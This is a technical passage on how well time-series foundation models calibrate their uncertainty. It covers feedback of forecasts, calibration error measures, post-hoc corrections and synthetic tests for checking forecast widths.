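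Feeding back medians can also make a model underestimate the noise, because a path of medians is smooth. For example, suppose a model estimates the noise variance by averaging over a context of 512 values. When 192 of those values are medians, only 320 contain noise, and the estimated standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.79. The normalisation scale *s* can shrink for the same reason.

Moirai 2.0 uses branching. It makes nine copies of the context and extends one with the 10% quantiles of the forecast, another with the 20% quantiles, and so on up to 90%. Forecasting from every copy gives 81 values for each step of the next block, which the software reduces to nine quantiles. This keeps some of the spread, but it treats the nine quantiles as equally likely values. None of them is below the 10% level or above the 90% level, so every branch is missing the tails.

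The next table compares the three methods on the autoregressive series, using a forecaster that knows the process exactly. It gives the standard deviation implied by the reported 80% interval at the first step after the forecaster's output is fed back as input.

| Method | Step 2, after a one-step block | Step 65, after a 64-step block |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.345 | 2.294 |
| Trajectories | 1.345 | 2.294 |
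| Branching | 1.02 | 1.84 |
| Point feedback | 1 | 1 |

At step 65, the 80% interval contains 70% of outcomes with branching and 42% with point feedback. With one-step blocks, branching is hardly better than point feedback. A pretrained model might behave differently because it has to infer the process from the context. Sixty-four consecutive values at the 90% quantile look like a shift in level, and a model that continued from the new level would spread its branches further apart.

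TiRex and YingLong do not feed their forecasts back in as inputs. Their training compares the forecast for a distant step directly with outcomes at that distance, so the head can learn the full spread there. To forecast beyond one pass, TiRex fills the gap with missing-value markers, and its pretraining prepares it for this by hiding whole stretches of series. This resembles the Kalman filter's skipped correction, because the input marks the passage of time without adding an invented observation. YingLong forecasts more steps than the user needs (2,048 in the tests by Adler and colleagues) and uses the later steps to improve the earlier ones.

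Each future that Sundial samples covers many steps at once, so its values can depend on each other if the network learned such dependence during training.

### Feedback and overconfidence in practice

Adler and colleagues compared these methods on forecasts of 256 steps. They ran Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 with block lengths from 16 to 128 steps, using branching and sampling with 100 trajectories. TiRex and YingLong, which need no feedback, served as a comparison. They used only the reviews, shopping, glucose and crime data, because the heart rate and patent data had too few observations for forecasts this long.

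All the models that fed forecasts back were overconfident at this distance, and more so with shorter blocks. The effect was strongest for branching. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes that fell inside its intervals was often over 15 percentage points too low, averaged over four intervals from 20% to 80%. Trajectories generally had a lower calibration error than branching at the same block length. TiRex and YingLong tended to be better calibrated than either, with no strong bias towards over- or underconfidence.

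The effect of block length is the most convincing evidence here, because only the number of feedbacks changes while the model, the data and the 256 steps stay the same. TiRex and YingLong differ from the other models in architecture and training as well as feedback, so their better calibration could have other causes. Adler and colleagues rely on an earlier finding by TiRex's developers that point feedback, the default in Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM, significantly harms probabilistic forecasts.

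Trajectories give the correct spread in the autoregressive example but were overconfident in the experiment, which may be partly due to the sampling. Adler and colleagues drew values by interpolating linearly between the nine quantiles. If such draws never go beyond the 10% and 90% quantiles, their standard deviation is only about two thirds of the correct one for a normal distribution. The models' errors may also contribute, since a sampled future that differs slightly from real series gives the model an unfamiliar context for the next block. Repeating the test with a model that outputs a full density, such as Toto 1.0, would show how much the missing tails matter.

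The better methods need more computation. A 256-step forecast made in blocks of 64 steps takes four passes through the network with point feedback, 28 with branching and about 300 with 100 trajectories.

It is less clear that feedback makes the centre of the forecast less accurate. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, tested TimeMixer, a point forecaster, in blocks of 96 steps on electricity transformer data. Its error was up to 28.8% higher when it received its own predictions as inputs than when it received the true values. But the true values contain information that no forecaster has in advance, and without them even a perfect forecaster's error rises from 1 to 2.294 in the autoregressive series. Nguyen and colleagues also compared feedback with models trained to predict the whole horizon in one pass, and feedback was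 at least as accurate in 7 of 12 cases.

### Carrying the noise level forward

The width can also change along the horizon because the noise itself changes. In many series, rough periods follow rough periods, and a forecast made during one should start wide and narrow gradually. The GARCH model, a classical model of changing variance, describes this with a recursion:

σₜ² = ω + α εₜ₋₁² + β σₜ₋₁²

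Here ε is the previous forecast error, and ω, α and β are constants. If α + β is 0.95, for example, the expected excess over the long-run variance shrinks by 5% per step and halves in about 14 steps.

Wang and colleagues built a learned counterpart into a neural forecaster, VolDy-VAE. It forecasts the whole horizon in one pass, with separate heads for the mean and the standard deviation. The standard-deviation head contains a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that updates a memory *h* as it moves along the series:

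*h*ₜ = GRU(*h*ₜ₋₁, *Z*ₜ)

σₜ = softplus(linear(*h*ₜ)) + ξ

*Z*ₜ encodes a patch of 24 time steps. The softplus function and the tiny constant ξ keep σ positive. The GRU processes the context patches, then continues through the future patches from its last hidden state, which carries the recent noise level into the forecast.

The memory *h* is meant to describe how noisy the series is at a given time, whereas the Kalman covariance *P* can grow with forecast distance because errors about an unobserved level accumulate. VolDy-VAE still has to learn from its training data how fast errors accumulate with distance.

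Wang and colleagues first tested it on a sine wave with added noise. In one version the noise standard deviation switched between 0.1 and 1.0, and in the other it followed 0.5 + 0.4 cos(*t*). The predicted σ had a correlation of 0.985 with the true one in the first version and 0.999 in the second. Doubling every predicted σ would leave these correlations unchanged, so they don't show that its values were right. In the cosine version, the mean, sin(*t*), has the same period as the noise level, so a network that locates its position in the cycle can output the correct σ without measuring the noise. A harder test would change the noise level at random times.

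The stronger evidence comes from replacing the GRU with a feed-forward network that computes σ for each patch separately. In four test settings, the feed-forward version's 95% intervals contained between 89.9% and 91.2% of outcomes, while the GRU version's contained between 94.1% and 94.7%. The GRU's intervals were also about 17% narrower. Its point errors were 4% to 11% lower in a related comparison, so more accurate interval centres explain some of the improvement, but probably not all. Wang and colleagues also count the GRU's smoother σ over time as an advantage. Smoothness alone is weak evidence on real data, where the true σ is unknown, because a σ that drifted slowly for no reason would also be smooth.

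On one transformer dataset, the recurrence accounts for only part of the gain over earlier models. At 720 steps, the CRPS was 0.280 for the best earlier model, 0.197 for the feed-forward version and 0.174 for the full VolDy-VAE. On another dataset, the feed-forward version scored 0.328, worse than the earlier model's 0.314, and adding the GRU lowered this to 0.310.

A smooth sequence of σ values also doesn't make the errors at neighbouring steps correlated. In VolDy-VAE, the noise is independent across steps given the encodings *Z*, so any correlation between steps has to come from the random draw of *Z*.

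### Why correct widths at each step can give the wrong total

This correlation matters to anyone who needs the total over several steps, such as a day's electricity demand. In the autoregressive series, the error at step 1 is *e*₁ and the error at step 2 is 0.9*e*₁ + *e*₂. The error of their sum is 1.9*e*₁ + *e*₂, with variance

1.9² + 1 = 4.61

Adding the two variances as if the steps were independent gives 1 + 1.81 = 2.81. An 80% interval based on that figure contains 68% of the totals, even though the interval for each step is exactly right.

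The gap grows with the number of steps. For a total over 24 steps, the correct standard deviation is 34.2, but treating the steps as independent gives 10.2, so the resulting 80% interval contains only 30% of totals. Adding up the 10% quantiles, and separately the 90% quantiles, assumes that all steps are high or low together and gives a standard deviation of 49.3, which is too large. With a coefficient of −0.9, high values tend to follow low ones, so errors partly cancel. The correct variance for two steps is 1.01, and treating the steps as independent makes the interval too wide.

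Quantiles for each step aren't enough to determine which of these cases applies, or to answer other questions about the whole horizon, such as how likely demand is to exceed a limit at some point during the day. Answering these questions requires trajectories with the correct dependence between steps. One-pass quantile models such as TiRex were better calibrated at each step, but their quantiles alone don't provide such trajectories.

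### One score for a whole trajectory

In *SGA*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) use trajectories to give each multi-step forecast a single uncertainty score. Their method, Slicing-Graphing-Alignment (SGA), samples 20 trajectories and cuts each into four-step slices. Each slice becomes a node in a graph and is linked to the next slice in its trajectory. SGA then merges slices that cover the same time steps and have nearly the same shape. The tolerance for merging is a quarter of the average season-to-season change in the history. For a 24-step forecast, the graph has 6 nodes besides its root if all trajectories agree and 120 if no two slices match.

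Each node *v* starts with a value *U*(*v*), the average entropy of the model's distributions over its four steps. Entropy is another measure of how spread out a distribution is. The node also receives a tenth of the score of every node that leads into it:

*B*(*v*) = *U*(*v*) + 0.1 Σ *B*(*w*)

The uncertainty score is the sum of *B* over the graph. In tests that removed one component at a time, merging was critical to the result, and the graph's structure contributed more than the entropies.

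Using 11 models and 27 datasets, Hu and colleagues tested whether forecasts with high scores had large errors. Their measure is 0% if the scores rank the forecasts exactly by error and 100% if the ranking is random. SGA averaged between 45% and 62%, depending on the model. The obvious alternative, the mean width of the 80% intervals, averaged between 88% and 100%. SGA did better than all the other methods tested in 260 of the 297 combinations of model and dataset.

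The weak relationship between widths and errors in this test is surprising, and a difference in units may partly explain it. The test divides each error by the typical seasonal change of its series. If the widths stay in original units, a series with values in the thousands gets a high uncertainty whatever its relative error, and ranking by width mostly ranks series by size. SGA's merging tolerance adjusts to each series, but its entropies may not. Dividing the widths by the same seasonal change would make the comparison fairer.

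SGA scores also can't be checked for calibration, because a score of 300, for example, doesn't correspond to a probability or interval. Multiplying all scores by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. For models that output quantiles, SGA draws one quantile level between 10% and 90% and uses it for eight steps in a row. This makes all eight steps high or low together, so the graph partly reflects the sampling rule. Within the Chronos families, larger models had lower SGA scores and lower errors. This is consistent with better forecasts, but it doesn't rule out overconfidence.

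### Checks on a model's rollout

An inspector should find out how many steps the model outputs at once and what the software adds to the context after each block. Plotting the width against the step over several blocks often shows the effect. A drop in width at every multiple of the block length is typical of point feedback. On simulated autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.9, the width divided by 2.56 should follow the correct standard deviations, which are 1 at the first step and 1.345 at the second, and then rise towards 2.294. Slightly larger values are reasonable because the model has to estimate the coefficient and the noise from the context.

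Changing the block length is a useful test on real series because it doesn't require knowing the process that generated the data. The forecast intervals for steps 33 to 64 should have the same widths whether the model produces them in one block of 64 or two blocks of 32. If a model accepts missing values, its forecast for five steps ahead should also match a one-step forecast made after four missing values. The local-level model gives a variance of 6.618 either way.

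If the software samples from a quantile head, the inspector should check that the 10% and 90% quantiles of the step 1 samples match the head's own. If the sampler draws only between the head's 10% and 90% quantiles, the samples' 80% interval covers only 64% of the head's distribution, even before any samples are fed back into the model.

Shuffling the values among a set of trajectories, separately at each step, tests for dependence between steps. It leaves the quantiles for each step the same, but changes the interval for the total if the steps depended on each other. In the autoregressive series, shuffling cuts the standard deviation of a 24-step total from 34.2 to about 10.2. If shuffling a model's trajectories for a series like this barely changes the spread of the total, the model has left out the dependence, and its intervals for totals will be much too narrow.

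## Check the reported probabilities against outcomes

An inspector can test whether a model's widths are right for real series by counting how many outcomes fell below each reported quantile. The checks on a rollout can't show this because they only compare the widths with each other.

### Choosing the data and counting the outcomes

The test series must be new to the model. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unknowingly included three datasets that some of the models, including TimesFM, had been trained on. On those datasets, the models trained on the data beat the best of the others by 47% to 184% in squared error. On the remaining datasets, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%. Such leakage could bias a calibration check in either direction. Smaller errors make intervals look too wide, unless the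 model has also learned to report narrower intervals for the series it was trained on.

Using an obscure dataset solves the problem only until a later model trains on it. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends testing a model only on data from after its knowledge cutoff.

The inspector then runs the model on many stretches of each series and records the quantiles for every step, usually at the nine levels from 10% to 90%. For models that sample trajectories, about 100 samples are enough. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested three such models and found that using 500 samples instead changed the calibration measures by at most 0.002.

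Counting outcomes below each quantile as well as inside each interval is important because interval counts can miss errors in the quantiles. If 15% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 95% fall below the 90% quantile, the 80% interval still contains 80% of outcomes, although both of its ends are too high. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a foundation model of that name, reports both counts for this reason. The model's median was above 50.0% of outcomes, while the two intervals tested contained 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should.

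The share of outcomes below the 10% quantile has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 independent outcomes and about 1 with 1,000. Overlapping forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Adler and colleagues moved the start of their 64-step forecasts forward by one, four or eight steps at a time, so most outcomes appeared in 8 to 64 forecasts. Their 360,490 forecasts of product reviews come from only 239 series.

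### Calibration error and its direction

The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) summarises the counts in one number:

PCE = average over levels τ of |share of outcomes below the τ quantile − τ|

It is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 if every outcome falls on the same side of all the quantiles. Because of the absolute value, the PCE doesn't show whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. Adler and colleagues therefore add a centred calibration error (CCE), which keeps the sign:

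CCE = average over *s* of (*s* − share of outcomes inside the *s* interval)

Here *s* is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A positive CCE means that too few outcomes fall inside, so the model is overconfident.

Two forecasters with the same PCE can have quite different faults. The following figures assume normally distributed outcomes:

| Fault in the forecast | PCE | CCE | Coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
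| Intervals 27% too narrow | 0.05 | 0.11 | 65% |
| All quantiles too high by 0.16 standard deviations | 0.05 | below 0.01 | 79% |

Adler and colleagues loosely treat a PCE below 0.05 as good calibration. A model at that threshold could still have an 80% interval that misses 35% of outcomes, so the PCE should be read together with the CCE. But overconfident and underconfident series can cancel out in the CCE's average.

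### Why CRPS and weighted quantile loss do not isolate calibration

Many benchmarks report the CRPS or the weighted quantile loss (WQL) instead. The WQL is the sum of the pinball losses over all quantile levels and forecast steps, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes. It approximates a scaled CRPS. Both scores improve with calibration, but they also improve with sharpness and an accurate centre, so a model can score better than another that is better calibrated.

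Suppose each outcome is the sum of a predictable signal with variance 3 and noise with variance 1. One forecaster ignores the signal and always reports the long-run distribution, which has a standard deviation of 2. It is perfectly calibrated. Another predicts the signal exactly but reports a standard deviation of 0.5 for the noise, half the correct value, so its 80% interval contains only 48% of outcomes. The expected CRPS, for which lower is better, is 1.13 for the calibrated forecaster and 0.61 for the overconfident one. Correcting the second forecaster's standard deviation would improve its score only to 0.56.

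On real data too, the forecaster with the best WQL can be less well calibrated than a competitor. On the blood glucose readings that Adler and colleagues used, the classical statistical model ARIMA had the lowest WQL of all seven forecasters, at 56.3 compared with 56.6 for TiRex, but its PCE was 0.141 compared with 0.031 for TiRex. On daily crime counts, the neural network N-BEATS had the best WQL, but its PCE of 0.103 was five times that of TiRex. *TinyCast* (2026), which presents a small foundation model, reports coverage alongside quantile loss because the loss combines calibration and sharpness.

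### Errors that cancel in the average

PCE is usually an average over all steps and all forecasts, so large errors can cancel out and leave it low. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* defines three versions of PCE, each of which prevents one way errors can cancel.

The pooled version counts outcomes from all forecast steps together. The horizon-wise version computes the PCE for each step and averages the results. The difference between the two is the horizon gap. If too many outcomes fall below the 10% quantile at one step and too few at another, the pooled error can be zero while the horizon-wise error is large.

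Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle show how large this gap can be. Their pooled error over 48 steps was a nearly perfect 0.008, but their horizon-wise error was 0.098. At individual steps, the share of outcomes below a quantile was off by up to 38 percentage points. These errors rose and fell with the hour of the day, so they seem to come from the daily cycle rather than from how far ahead the forecast was. Someone planning for the morning rush would face the full error for that hour, even though the pooled error is small.

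Errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts at the same step. The quantile-conditioned calibration error (QCE) groups the forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile and checks each group. Suppose half of a model's 10% quantiles are low and half are high. No outcomes fall below the low ones, and 20% of outcomes fall below the high ones. The overall share is then exactly right:

½ × 0% + ½ × 20% = 10%

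The PCE at this level is therefore zero. The conditioned error is

½ × |0 − 0.10| + ½ × |0.20 − 0.10| = 0.10

The difference between the conditioned error and the horizon-wise error is the conditioning gap.

Real forecasts come close to this example. The pooled error of Moirai-Small's 10% quantiles for air pollution was only 0.015. But in the fifth of forecasts with the lowest quantiles, 2% of outcomes fell below the quantile, compared with 26% in the fifth with the highest. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. In both cases the forecasts were too extreme, with high forecasts too high or low forecasts too low. Every other case the study lists shows the same pattern.

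Estimating the conditioned error is harder than counting, because a predicted value may occur only once. The study uses isotonic regression, which fits the share of outcomes below the quantile with a curve that can only rise or stay level as the predicted value increases. In the example above, it finds the 0% and 20%. However, the method can miss a real error. If the shares were reversed, with 20% below the low quantiles and none below the high ones, the best permitted curve would be flat at 10%, and the estimated error would be zero.

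This check can also indicate a problem that isn't there. A flexible curve follows random fluctuations, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive conditioning gap. To measure this effect, the study randomly exchanged the records of hits and misses between series while leaving the forecasts in place. In datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, chance alone produced an average gap of 0.043, about two thirds of the observed gap. Repeated values can also cause false alarms. For example, the correct forecast for solar power at night is zero at every quantile, and every outcome counts as "at or below" it, so a perfect forecast appears badly wrong.

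Even a correct estimate of the conditioned error would not reveal forecaster B's flaw. The forecaster's quantiles never change, so all its forecasts fall into a single group. An inspector would still have to sort the days by type to find the flaw.

### What the measurements show about foundation models

Adler and colleagues tested the five foundation models from their head-swap experiment, with their original heads, on the same six datasets. They trained ARIMA and N-BEATS on each dataset as baselines. The forecasts covered 64 steps. The next table gives the PCE, with the range across the five foundation models.

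| Dataset | Foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shopping, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

The foundation models' errors were near or below 0.05 on every dataset except patents, where all seven forecasters did badly. Outside the patent data, the foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, with CCE ranging from −0.061 to 0.105. Both baselines, by contrast, were underconfident on all five datasets. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because the foundation models train on a loss that rewards correct quantiles.

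The comparison with ARIMA is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. As a control, Adler and colleagues tested the models on pure Gaussian noise, where a fitted ARIMA model should give almost exactly the right interval. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, and its CCE was −0.244, close to the −0.25 that doubling every width would produce. The software may therefore have computed ARIMA's quantiles incorrectly, which may also have inflated its errors on the real data. The foundation models' low errors don't depend on this comparison. On pure noise, their PCE was between 0.004 and 0.012.

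*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reaches a less favourable conclusion, that miscalibration is widespread. It tested 14 models on 55 configurations of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, which combine data from areas such as energy, traffic, weather and sales with different sampling frequencies. Six of the models illustrate the range:

| Model | Pooled PCE | Horizon-wise PCE | QCE |
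|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

On average, the horizon-wise error was 40% larger than the pooled error. Among the model-dataset combinations that could be tested for significance, 82% had a significant horizon gap and 65% a significant conditioning gap, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Conditioning also narrows the differences between models, and all except Sundial and the two versions of Chronos-T5 have a conditioned error between 0.116 and 0.128.

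Sundial's main fault is visible even without the finer measures. Its 80% interval covered only 40% of outcomes.

The two studies' numbers are closer than their conclusions suggest. Averaged over the six datasets of Adler and colleagues, PCE is 0.056 for TiRex and 0.058 for Chronos-Bolt. In the larger study, their pooled errors are 0.050 and 0.051. This close match is partly a coincidence, because the averages from Adler and colleagues depend heavily on the patents dataset, and both would be near 0.03 without it. Still, neither study gives a reason to think the other measured pooled calibration wrongly. The larger study's results look worse for foundation models because it includes Chronos-T5 and Sundial, which Adler and colleagues did not test, and because it counts errors that cancel in a pooled average.

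Both studies found that calibration gets worse the further ahead a model forecasts. On the 21 GIFT-Eval configurations with forecasts of several lengths, the horizon-wise error rose from 0.073 at an average length of 49 steps to 0.144 at 737 steps, and the horizon gap nearly tripled.

Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six models partly on recently collected data, which reduces the risk of leakage. They measured how far the share of outcomes outside the 80% interval was from the correct 20%. For Sundial, the difference was about 0.45 on Polish electricity data, so its interval covered only about 35% of outcomes. The difference was more than 0.50 on prices of a US stock index fund, so the interval covered less than 30%. These results, on different data, support the larger study's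 finding about Sundial. TiRex's coverage was within 4 percentage points of 80% in every test on the electricity data.

TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated on traffic counts 10 seconds ahead, but at 1,800 steps their 80% intervals covered only about 7% and 24% of outcomes. This drop agrees with the earlier finding that feeding forecasts back into models makes them overconfident. The exact figures are less reliable, because the recording lasts about two hours and contains only two test windows of that length. Toto covered either 73% or 87% of outcomes under the same conditions, since the measure shows how far coverage was from 80% but not in which direction. Michael and colleagues attribute Toto's better calibration to its mixture of Student-t distributions. But Toto also carries uncertainty forward by sampling trajectories, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

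### Correcting the stated probabilities

If a model's quantiles are consistently wrong, users can correct them without retraining it. If 20% of past outcomes fell below the model's 10% quantile, users can relabel it as the 20% quantile. The corrected 10% quantile is the one that had 10% of past outcomes below it, perhaps the model's 4% quantile. Users learn this mapping from old labels to new ones on past forecasts, then apply it to all future forecasts.

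With enough past data, such a map can remove the pooled error completely, but it can't repair errors that differ between steps. Suppose 4% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile at step 1 and 16% fall below it at step 24. Using a lower quantile reduces both shares, which helps at step 24 but makes step 1 worse, and using a higher quantile does the reverse. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that no single map can reduce the horizon-wise error below half the original horizon gap. The gap here is 0.06, so at least 0.03 of error will remain.

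Errors that differ between high and low forecasts cause the same problem. If 0% of outcomes fall below the low quantiles and 20% below the high ones, a single map shifts both groups in the same direction. Relabelling can even do harm, as in a case constructed in the study where every map that corrects the pooled coverage raises the conditioned error by almost 0.5.

Across the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows, isotonic regression fitted to the earliest fifth of each dataset reduced the pooled error by 37%, but the horizon-wise error by only 19% and the conditioned error by only 15%. The horizon gap grew by 24% because relabelling removed much of the pooled error but not the errors that cancel between steps. The three other methods the researchers tried performed similarly, because all four estimate the same curve of forecast against observed probabilities.

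Relabelling helps most when all forecasts share the same fault. It reduced the pooled errors of Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM by 51% to 62%, but those of the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models by only 9% to 24%. The horizon-wise error fell in only 62% of the individual combinations of model and dataset. For Moirai-Small's traffic forecasts, whose errors occur at particular hours, the horizon-wise error rose from 0.105 to 0.117.

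A better PCE after relabelling also doesn't guarantee a usable interval. If an interval labelled 80% covers 65% of outcomes, relabelling turns it into a correct 65% interval. Someone who needs an 80% interval has to use quantiles further out, which a model that outputs only the levels from 10% to 90% doesn't provide. Chronos-2 can output levels closer to 0% and 100%. On daily Seattle traffic, its 90% interval covered only 77% of outcomes, and replacing the interval's ends with roughly the 2% and 98% quantiles raised coverage to 91%.

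### Corrections based on recent errors

Conformal prediction builds or adjusts intervals using the sizes of past errors. A simple version measures how far each past outcome fell outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the outcome fell inside. Moving both ends of future intervals outward by the 80% quantile of these distances makes the intervals cover about 80% of outcomes. This works for any forecaster if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

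*Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) applies the method to pretrained models. They suit it well because they need no training data from the new series, so more of that series can be used for calibration. But the order of errors in a time series is often informative, since large errors tend to follow large ones. According to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the main difficulty is to maintain coverage with narrow intervals despite such dependence, changing conditions and correlated errors between steps.

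Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, measured how often prediction intervals contain the outcome when the size of the errors changes over time. The 80% intervals of Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM covered about 80% of daily bike rental counts overall, but less than 60% in some stretches of 100 forecasts. Errors were largest in summer, when demand peaked.

The correction first estimates a standard deviation from the model's reported quantiles and divides each past forecast error by it. If the reported widths were right, these ratios would have a variance of 1 at all times. A GARCH model, the recursion for changing variance described earlier, forecasts how large the next ratio is likely to be, and the method scales the interval's width to match. For example, after several errors twice as large as the model reported, the next interval becomes wider. The method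 also estimates the shape of the error distribution.

Cho and Matteson compared this method with four conformal methods designed for time series, using three models and four datasets. They mainly measured how far the coverage of 100 consecutive forecasts typically was from the correct 80%. A perfect forecaster would score about 0.04 by chance if its hits and misses were independent. For forecasts one to four steps ahead, the original intervals scored between 0.073 and 0.120, and the corrected ones between 0.045 and 0.064. The volatility correction had the best score in 34 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and forecast distance.

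The conformal methods did worse than the uncorrected intervals by this measure in 35 of the 36 combinations, although two of them kept overall coverage close to 80%. One reason may be that they react slowly. Quantile tracking, one of the four, widens the interval by a fixed amount after a miss, however large, while GARCH responds to the squared error.

The volatility correction also has drawbacks. On bike rentals, its 80% intervals covered between 82% and 85% of outcomes and were usually wider than the original intervals. For 95% intervals, its advantage was smaller when forecasting further ahead, partly because GARCH forecasts return to the long-run variance after a few steps.

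A corrected interval may be all a user needs, but it can hide the model's behavior from an inspector. Suppose the volatility correction were applied to a forecaster whose intervals have the same width every day. If rough days came in clusters, the corrected intervals would widen and narrow with the series, but all of that adjustment would come from the GARCH model, which uses only the network's forecasts and their errors. Reliable corrected intervals are therefore no evidence about what the network computes. An inspector who wants to know whether the model itself tracks uncertainty should switch off any such correction and work with the original quantiles.

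## Vary the noise and the length of history in controlled series

Even with the original quantiles, real outcomes can't show whether the width of a model's forecasts follows the true uncertainty from one forecast to the next. In a synthetic series, an experimenter can change that uncertainty by a known amount and check whether the width changes by the same amount.

### Matched pairs of histories

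A generator is a program that turns a few parameters and a list of random draws into a series. To make a matched pair, the experimenter runs the generator twice with the same draws but changes one parameter, such as the size of the noise. Any difference between the two histories then comes from that parameter. The model forecasts from both histories, and the experimenter computes the reference forecast for each, which is the correct predictive distribution for the known process. One way to compare the changes is

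response = log(*W*₂/*W*₁) / log(*R*₂/*R*₁)

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the model's widths for the two histories and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the correct ones. A response of 1 is right, 0 means that the width didn't change, and a negative value means that it moved in the wrong direction. If the correct width doubles and the model's width grows by 41%, the response is 0.5.

A model whose widths are all 20% too narrow can still have a response of 1, so this test doesn't replace the calibration checks.

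Using the same random draws in both histories removes most of the chance variation from the comparison. The standard deviation of 100 normal values typically misses the true one by about 7%, so widths estimated from two independent histories would typically differ by about 10% even if the noise were the same, and a single independent pair could not reveal a 10% increase in noise. The experimenter still repeats the test with many sets of draws, since a model may respond well to one history and badly to another.

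Some pairs of histories should produce forecasts of the same width. For example, if the noise is symmetric, reversing the sign of every value should flip the forecast without changing its width. If a model's forecasts for the two histories differ in width, something other than the noise is affecting them.

### Change the noise relative to the signal

The experimenter has to change the noise while leaving the predictable part of the series alone. Multiplying the whole series by a constant scales both, so it tests only the normalisation around the network.

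When the standard deviation of the noise added to a known sine wave of amplitude 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the correct width doubles from 0.26 to 0.51. The standard deviation of the whole context rises only 3%, from 0.714 to 0.735, because the wave accounts for most of it. A model that divides by this standard deviation and always outputs the same normalised width would therefore have a response of about 0.04, and any response beyond that has to come from the layers.

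This separation is impossible in some of the simplest generators. In a series of independent noise, or an autoregressive series centred on zero, the noise produces every value, so doubling it doubles the whole series. The experimenter can instead keep the total variance fixed and change how much of it is predictable:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = φ *x*ₜ + √(1 − φ²) *e*ₜ₊₁

The draws *e* and the series *x* both have variance 1, whatever the coefficient φ. When φ is 0, past values don't help predict the next one, and the correct width for the next step is 2.56. When φ is 0.9, the correct width is 1.12. Because the overall spread is the same in both cases, a model can produce the narrower width only if its layers detect the dependence between neighbouring values.

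### A shock in a GARCH series

The noise level can also change within a series. In the GARCH recursion introduced earlier, let the constant be 0.1, the weight on the last squared shock 0.1 and the persistence 0.8. The current variance is 1, which is also the long-run variance. One history ends with a shock of 3 and the other with no shock, so the variances for the next step are

0.1 + 0.1 × 3² + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

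0.1 + 0.1 × 0² + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9

The correct widths are 3.44 and 2.43, a ratio of √2, or 1.41. The series has mean zero, so the best point forecast is zero after both histories, and checking only the centre of the forecast would show no difference. Normalisation contributes little here too, because one shock of 3 in a context of 512 values raises the standard deviation by about 1%.

The difference should fade over the horizon. The gap between the expected variance and its long-run value shrinks by 10% per step, so the ratio of the standard deviations falls to 1.28 at step 5, 1.17 at step 10 and 1.06 at step 20. An inspector can compare the model's ratio with the expected one at every step. Histories ending in shocks of −3 and 3 should give the same forecast widths. If only the positive shock widens the forecast, the model may be responding to the level of the last value.

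A response below 1 in this test doesn't necessarily mean the model is at fault, because the reference forecast uses the exact constants and the current variance, while the model has only the history. Even with constant variance, about one or two of 512 normal values should fall more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, so a single shock is weak evidence that the noise has risen. A GARCH model fitted to the same history is a fairer benchmark, and the inspector can compute its response in the same way.

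A process with stronger dependence makes the test easier to pass. *ProbRes* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a series in which each value has variance 1 + 0.5*x*², where *x* is the previous value. The variance is 1 after a value of 0 and 5.5 after a value of 3, so the correct width is 2.35 times as large after a 3 as after a 0.

### Shorten the history

The length of the history affects the model uncertainty. Suppose a series consists of independent normal values with known variance σ² and an unknown mean, and the forecaster has seen *n* of them. The best estimate of the mean is their average, which has a variance of σ²/*n*. The next value adds its own noise, so the predictive variance is

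σ² + σ²/*n* = σ²(1 + 1/*n*)

With σ² = 1, the predictive variance is 1.25 after 4 values and 1.01 after 100. The correct forecast distribution is therefore only 11% wider after 4 values than after 100, a difference that a test could easily miss.

The effect is much larger if the variance is unknown too. The forecaster then has to use the sample standard deviation, and the correct distribution is a Student-t with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The half-width of the 90% interval is

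*t* × √(1 + 1/*n*) sample standard deviations

where *t* is the 95% quantile of that distribution. For *n* = 5, this gives 2.132 × 1.095 = 2.34.

| Values in the history | Correct half-width of the 90% interval, in sample standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 1.92 |
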